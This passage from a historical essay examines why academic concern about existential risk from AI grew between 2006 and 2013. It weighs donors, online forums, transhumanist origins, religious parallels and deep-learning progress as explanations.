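Keyword searches are especially unreliable for the early literature because writers hadn't settled on a vocabulary. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine". Chalmers put "singularity" in his title and listed "an end to the human race" among the dangers, wording that a search for "human extinction" would not match. A search finds a paper like his only if one of the chosen phrases appears elsewhere in the text or record that the database covers. Because "existential risk" was Bostrom's term, a search for it is more likely to find people who had read him than people who reached the same worry independently.

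Bareis and colleagues studied the assumptions behind the 81 papers rather than the growth of the field, and did not break the papers down by year. Readers can count those from before 2013 in the team's *Full list of literature corpus* (2025). The article's reference list gives some indication, though it also includes works from outside the 81. Of its 109 references, the earliest two about existential risk from AI are an article by Bostrom and the published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on how suddenly AI might take off, both from 2013. The reference list does not include Chalmers's article or Omohundro's paper on AI drives.

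This suggests that a reader who came to the academic debate through the review would find little of what philosophers and AI researchers wrote between 2006 and 2012. The early work may still have had influence, since the authors were writing about recent arguments and had no need to trace their origins.

Much of the early writing also appeared outside the kind of publication that such databases cover best. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who reviewed proposed responses to the risk in 2015, observed that blogs, books, commentaries and other publications without peer review dominated the debate. Bareis and colleagues cite this observation and deliberately excluded such work, because they wanted to judge arguments that had already faced some scrutiny. They thought many of the papers they included made bold predictions while ignoring the money, chips and politics that AI development depends on, and they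 wanted policymakers to concentrate on present problems instead.

Leaving out blogs is mostly reasonable when measuring academic attention, since a blog post by someone outside the universities is little evidence of what academics were doing. But counting only journal articles also leaves out books. Such a count would include Bostrom's 2012 article in *Minds and Machines* if the search terms matched, but would exclude Yudkowsky's chapters for Oxford University Press, all 20 chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses*, and the pages on the danger from AI in Russell and Norvig's textbook.

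Counts also don't separate supporters from critics. The 81 papers include Thorstad's attack on the singularity hypothesis and an article that rejects moral concern for the very distant future as "utter folly". Bareis and colleagues suspected that most critics published in places their search did not cover. If so, the total understates how many academics were working on the subject and overstates how much they agreed.

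## Why the attention grew: money, online forums and historians' explanations

Counting papers can show that academics wrote more about the danger from AI, but not why. Some people credit a few rich donors, and others credit the internet forums where the argument continued between conferences. Several critical historians think transhumanists found a way to make their older movement respectable. The simplest explanation is that AI got better. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different things about when attention should have grown and among whom, so they can be checked against the dates.

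### The donors

Brian and Sabine Atkins paid for the founding of Yudkowsky's institute in 2000, when it still aimed to speed up AI. Peter Thiel provided early funding, according to New Statesman (2025). In April 2006, a month before the first Summit, which Thiel also helped pay for, the blog Fight Aging! described him as the institute's "advisor and patron". The blogger thought Thiel's name would greatly influence other rich people because he had a reputation for knowing where technology was going.

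Emerson, the institute's director, wrote to the blogger that he couldn't take all the credit for Thiel's support, and that Thiel admired the institute's aims and especially Yudkowsky's work. If so, the ideas attracted Thiel before his money could do much to promote them. The institute also didn't have much money. In the same exchange Emerson complained about the lack of funding and of exceptional people studying the problem, and in 2011 the institute was working out of four apartments in Berkeley.

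Thiel's support did not commit the institute, now called MIRI, to his opinions. According to New Statesman, he has said that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist", while MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

The money at Oxford came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and writer. In 2005 he gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom heard about Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. The institute's staff say Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point, and he can no longer remember the order of the dinners.

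Bostrom would probably have kept writing about existential risk without Martin's gift. He had published on it in 2002 and was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford by 2003. But he could hardly have hired three researchers or hosted the conferences of 2008, 2011 and 2012 by himself, so the gift explains much of what happened at Oxford. It also meant that the institute's staff did not have to teach and, over time, felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways, so a search of journals will miss some of their work.

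The gift doesn't explain why the institute turned to AI at least five years later, when machine learning was advancing. Much of the later money followed attention rather than causing it. Donations to MIRI and similar organisations increased as interest in AI risk grew in 2014 and 2015. Elon Musk donated to Bostrom's institute only after publicly praising Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Ough calls his donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety.

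### DeepMind and the 2010 Summit

One of the Summits may have had its largest effect through the introductions it led to. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, founded the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and they needed an investor. According to *Book Review*, a Substack post about Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel.

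In Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), Hassabis recalls meeting Thiel at a party in Thiel's house. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the bishop and the knight, which players count as equal in value although they have different strengths. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

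The two accounts are compatible, since Yudkowsky's introduction could easily have led to the party. It is less clear who decided to invest. Hassabis said in a 2017 talk that Thiel made up his mind in the first meeting. But Shortform's (2026) summary of an interview with Mallaby gives a larger role to Luke Nosek of Thiel's firm Founders Fund, who championed the investment when most people thought AI was a dead end.

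The Summit probably gave Hassabis access to an investor rather than his interest in AI. If he really prepared for a year, he must have had Thiel in mind by about the summer of 2009. His Summit talk, which DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis* lists among its recommended links, was about using neuroscience to build general AI. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same biography, quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared its assumption that AI would be safest if a single project led its development, and he imagined a group of elite scientists working on it at a secluded research centre.

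Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Two years later, a DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players, which many researchers had not expected for another decade. If advances like this made academics worry, the 2010 Summit may have spread concern about AI by helping DeepMind to build it.

This may matter less than it seems, because DeepMind was one laboratory among many and Hassabis might have reached Thiel or another investor some other way. By late 2012 Thiel had decided against investing more, reportedly because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Other investors took his place, including Musk and a fund belonging to Jaan Tallinn, who had alarmed Huw Price in a Copenhagen taxi. Tallinn's fund joined in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. The LessWrong reviewer suggests that Musk's boasting about the company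 to Google's Larry Page may have helped prompt Google to buy it.

### Mailing lists and blogs

Several of the people the donors supported had already met online. In the 1990s Bostrom joined the Extropians, an internet community of transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Other members included Yudkowsky, who often corresponded with Bostrom, and Anders Sandberg and Eric Drexler, both of whom Bostrom later hired. When Sandberg arrived in Oxford in January 2006, he and Bostrom lodged with Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time. Martin's gift therefore gave university jobs to people from an existing network and put them close to well-known academics.

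In November 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human reasoning. In 2009 Yudkowsky's essays became the core of a new forum, LessWrong, where readers could publish posts and vote on them. Most of the essays were about how to think clearly, and AI was one subject among several. Their broader focus probably attracted readers who would not have gone to a conference about the singularity.

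Late in 2008 the two men argued for several weeks on Overcoming Bias about how suddenly AI might overtake people. MIRI published the exchange as a book in 2013, and Bareis and colleagues cite that book in their review of the academic literature. Chalmers also answered one of Hanson's blog posts in a footnote, so some blog writing reached the academic record.

Forums had an advantage over the Summits, which took up one or two days a year, because people could raise an objection, get a reply the same evening and come back to it months later. But few established academics say that a forum changed their minds. Chalmers had already defended the idea on television when he found Yudkowsky's website in 1997.

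The forums more likely influenced people who were not yet academics. A student who began reading LessWrong in 2009 would have needed several years to become a researcher, so most of the effect would appear after 2012. AI was also improving quickly by then, which makes the two causes hard to separate. The comparison with Kurzweil is one hint that the writing mattered. He was far more famous than Yudkowsky, and Singularity University, which he helped to found, took over the Summits in 2012. Yet the research community that worries about controlling AI grew up largely around Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Publicity was evidently not enough to build such a community, although Kurzweil's optimism also gave his readers less reason to see a problem to work on.

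In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined this community's web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. In their account, these activities recruit new members and shape what members accept as knowledge. This describes well how a small group can grow and remain fairly uniform, but it fits the years after 2012 better than the period of the Summits. The process doesn't show that the community is wrong, since physics students also learn from people who accept the basic assumptions of physics. It would be more worrying if serious critics had no way to be heard.

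### Transhumanism recast as safety

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, gives a less flattering explanation. She calls effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In her account, transhumanists found it easier to win support for radical technologies by promising to make them safe than by praising them.

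The Extropians of the 1980s and 1990s were libertarians, often openly hostile to government. By the late 1990s their politics embarrassed Bostrom, the sociologist James Hughes and others who wanted academics and policymakers to take transhumanism seriously. They founded new organisations, and Gleiberman counts the Future of Humanity Institute among them. In 2002 Hughes advised fellow transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and support government action to keep the new technologies safe and distribute them fairly.

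Gleiberman thinks transhumanists then made their case in two ways, by presenting the technologies as charity and by emphasising existential risk. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors on its website that a small donation could hardly do more good anywhere else, because greater-than-human AI would directly solve problems such as cancer and world hunger. Gleiberman considers the emphasis on risk more effective, because supporters who admit a project's dangers protect it from critics, a tactic she calls "inoculation".

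Her best evidence that the two approaches share a goal is Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste". Bostrom calculated that colonising our part of the universe one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He still concluded that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should put preventing existential catastrophe ahead of colonising sooner. To see why, suppose, using an invented figure, that the colonies would last a billion years and that their value is spread evenly over that time. A year's delay would lose a billionth of the total value, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a hundredth of the total, as much as arriving ten million years earlier.

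Gleiberman is right that this is a transhumanist argument for safety, since its purpose is to protect a future of technology and space travel. But anyone who accepts it should be willing to wait a very long time for a small gain in safety, and people who only wanted the technology sooner would be unlikely to recommend that.

The order of events is a bigger problem for her explanation. Bostrom was studying existential risks by 2001, so he did not take the idea from Hughes's strategy document. Good wrote in 1959 about the possible extermination of the human race, decades before the Extropians existed. Transhumanists did not invent the worry to improve their image, though wanting to be respectable may have affected how they expressed it. Gleiberman notes that "intelligence explosion" and "artificial general intelligence" have replaced "singularity" because they sound less fringe. Müller and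 Bostrom avoided "singularity" in their 2012 survey for a similar reason. The Singularity Institute dropped the word from its name a few weeks later, but it had just sold that name.

Yudkowsky's warnings are also unlikely to be a disguise. New Statesman denies that he is a serious person, but it describes him as having dramatically changed his mind since the early 2000s and as very serious in his belief that AI will kill everyone. If he secretly wanted the technology, he would have little reason to campaign for a halt. Gleiberman's description fits some of the investors and founders better, because they worried about AI while funding or building it.

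She traces effective altruism's founders to an online subculture that formed around Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others in the mid-2000s. According to Ough, one founder, the philosopher Toby Ord, started instead from Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin a coat to save a drowning child should also give money to save a child far away. Ord pledged to give away everything he earned above a modest allowance. He was also an early member of Bostrom's institute, so both accounts may be partly right. But Ord first met his co-founder Will MacAskill in 2009, so the movement can help to explain the later donations but not the first Summits or *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

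SJ Beard and Émile Torres proposed a more gradual history in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2020), dividing research on existential risk into three waves. The first was openly transhumanist, the second grew out of effective altruism, and the third drew on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. Their history keeps the most convincing part of Gleiberman's account, the founders' transhumanism, but doesn't treat everyone who came later as part of the same campaign.

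### Ideology and religion

Torres was more critical in a later paper, *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), written with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The two grouped seven movements, from transhumanism to longtermism (the view that we should give priority to the very long-term future). They traced the group back to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and argued that the same ideology lies behind both the race to build human-level AI and the warnings about it. DeepMind's early history gives them some support, since Yudkowsky introduced its founders to their first investor. But the grouping puts Kurzweil, who looks forward to the singularity, with people who want to prevent one, so it can't explain why their advice is so different. It also does little to explain the views of someone like Selman, who had no obvious connection to any of the seven movements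 and found the warnings too alarmist until AI improved.

The artist and researcher Grba (2025) points out in the essay *Insidious Imaginaries* that, under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that never made much technological progress could count as an existential catastrophe, alongside a nuclear holocaust. This is a good objection to the part of the definition about lost potential, which depends on what one hopes humanity will achieve. It doesn't affect the part about extinction, because people with no interest in colonising space also have reason to object to AI that could kill everyone.

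Grba is less convincing about the machines themselves. He thinks one version of the worry, including Bostrom's, depends on the premise that any intelligent agent will try to dominate because evolution made animals that way. Omohundro and Bostrom didn't need this premise, because they argued that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, even winning at chess. Grba also complains that Bostrom takes the possibility of superintelligence for granted, an objection Chalmers had tried to answer in 2010.

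Other scholars have compared belief in the singularity to religion, as Horvitz did when he mentioned the Rapture. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared it in detail to early Christian hopes that God would destroy the present world, create a perfect one and raise the righteous in glorified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil also expected people to escape death and leave their weak bodies behind, but through evolution or the inevitable progress of technology rather than through God.

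The parallel helps explain why some audiences found the singularity so exciting. It fits Yudkowsky and Bostrom less well, because they thought disaster was a real possibility and salvation was not guaranteed. Yet academics went on to study mostly their version. People have also hoped for a new world for thousands of years, so that hope alone can't explain why the subject grew in one decade rather than another.

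Even if one of these histories were completely correct, it would not show that AI is safe. Omohundro's argument about the chess robot is no stronger or weaker because he spoke at a Singularity Summit. But how people came to a belief does affect how much weight their agreement deserves. If fifty people believe that AI is dangerous because they read the same forum and took jobs at institutes with the same donors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that of fifty people who reached the conclusion separately.

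### AI progress after 2012

In autumn 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and over the next few years deep learning spread through AI research. Ough's account of Bostrom's institute shows how this could turn people already studying catastrophe towards AI. Bostrom had been writing a book about many kinds of catastrophic risk, and its one chapter on AI grew into the whole book, *Superintelligence*. Bill Gates praised it, and Sam Altman, then head of a Silicon Valley start-up programme, called it the best thing he had seen on the risk. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

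*Superintelligence* came out when AI was visibly improving, so it is impossible to say how well it would have done in 2006. *Global Catastrophic Risks* covered some of the same arguments in 2008 and made far less of an impression, but it was a collection of academic essays on many dangers, while *Superintelligence* had a single subject and an author who liked to tell stories.

AI researchers had apparently heard little from the people who were worried about AI. A speaker in the podcast episode *EP 7* recalled that the two groups mostly didn't talk and that each thought the other was crazy, reckless or unscrupulous. Some researchers also feared that the warnings would hurt funding. A 2015 meeting, evidently the one in Puerto Rico where Selman spoke, brought Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI that year, together with Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The podcast may exaggerate the earlier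 separation for dramatic effect, since Hassabis had known Yudkowsky since 2010. Still, if the description is roughly right, seven Summits had done little to bring most AI researchers into the discussion.

Improvements in AI can't explain the interest that came before them. In 2009, when Chalmers spoke in New York and Shulman and his co-authors took their papers to Tokyo, Horvitz and Selman thought that many of their colleagues found the pace of progress disappointing. Progress also doesn't determine what people worry about. Some researchers impressed by deep learning thought only of unemployment or surveillance. Those who thought of extinction could draw on arguments that Good, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Bostrom had already worked out.

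| Explanation | When and where attention should have grown | How well this fits |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Within a few years of a large gift, mainly at the institute that received it | Well for Oxford from 2008, but the first major money for technical AI safety came after 2014 |
| Online forums | Gradually from 2006, first among students and people outside universities | Well for the Singularity Institute's young authors; hard to test after 2012 |
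| Transhumanism recast as safety | From about 2002, among people with ties to the movement | Well for the founders of the institutes, but not for Good in 1959 or for Selman |
| Religious hopes | At no particular time | The dates can't test it |
| AI progress | From about 2012, mainly among AI researchers | Well for Selman's colleagues, but not for philosophers in 2009 |

These explanations are easiest to tell apart in 2013. The institute had sold the Summits, Musk had not yet given Bostrom's institute any money, and *Superintelligence* was still a year away. Yet that August the panel in Beijing on what would happen if AI succeeded drew a larger audience than many of the conference's main lectures. The forums may have contributed, since their readers had been growing up and entering the field. But the biggest recent change in the work of the AI researchers in that room was that neural networks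 had begun to succeed.
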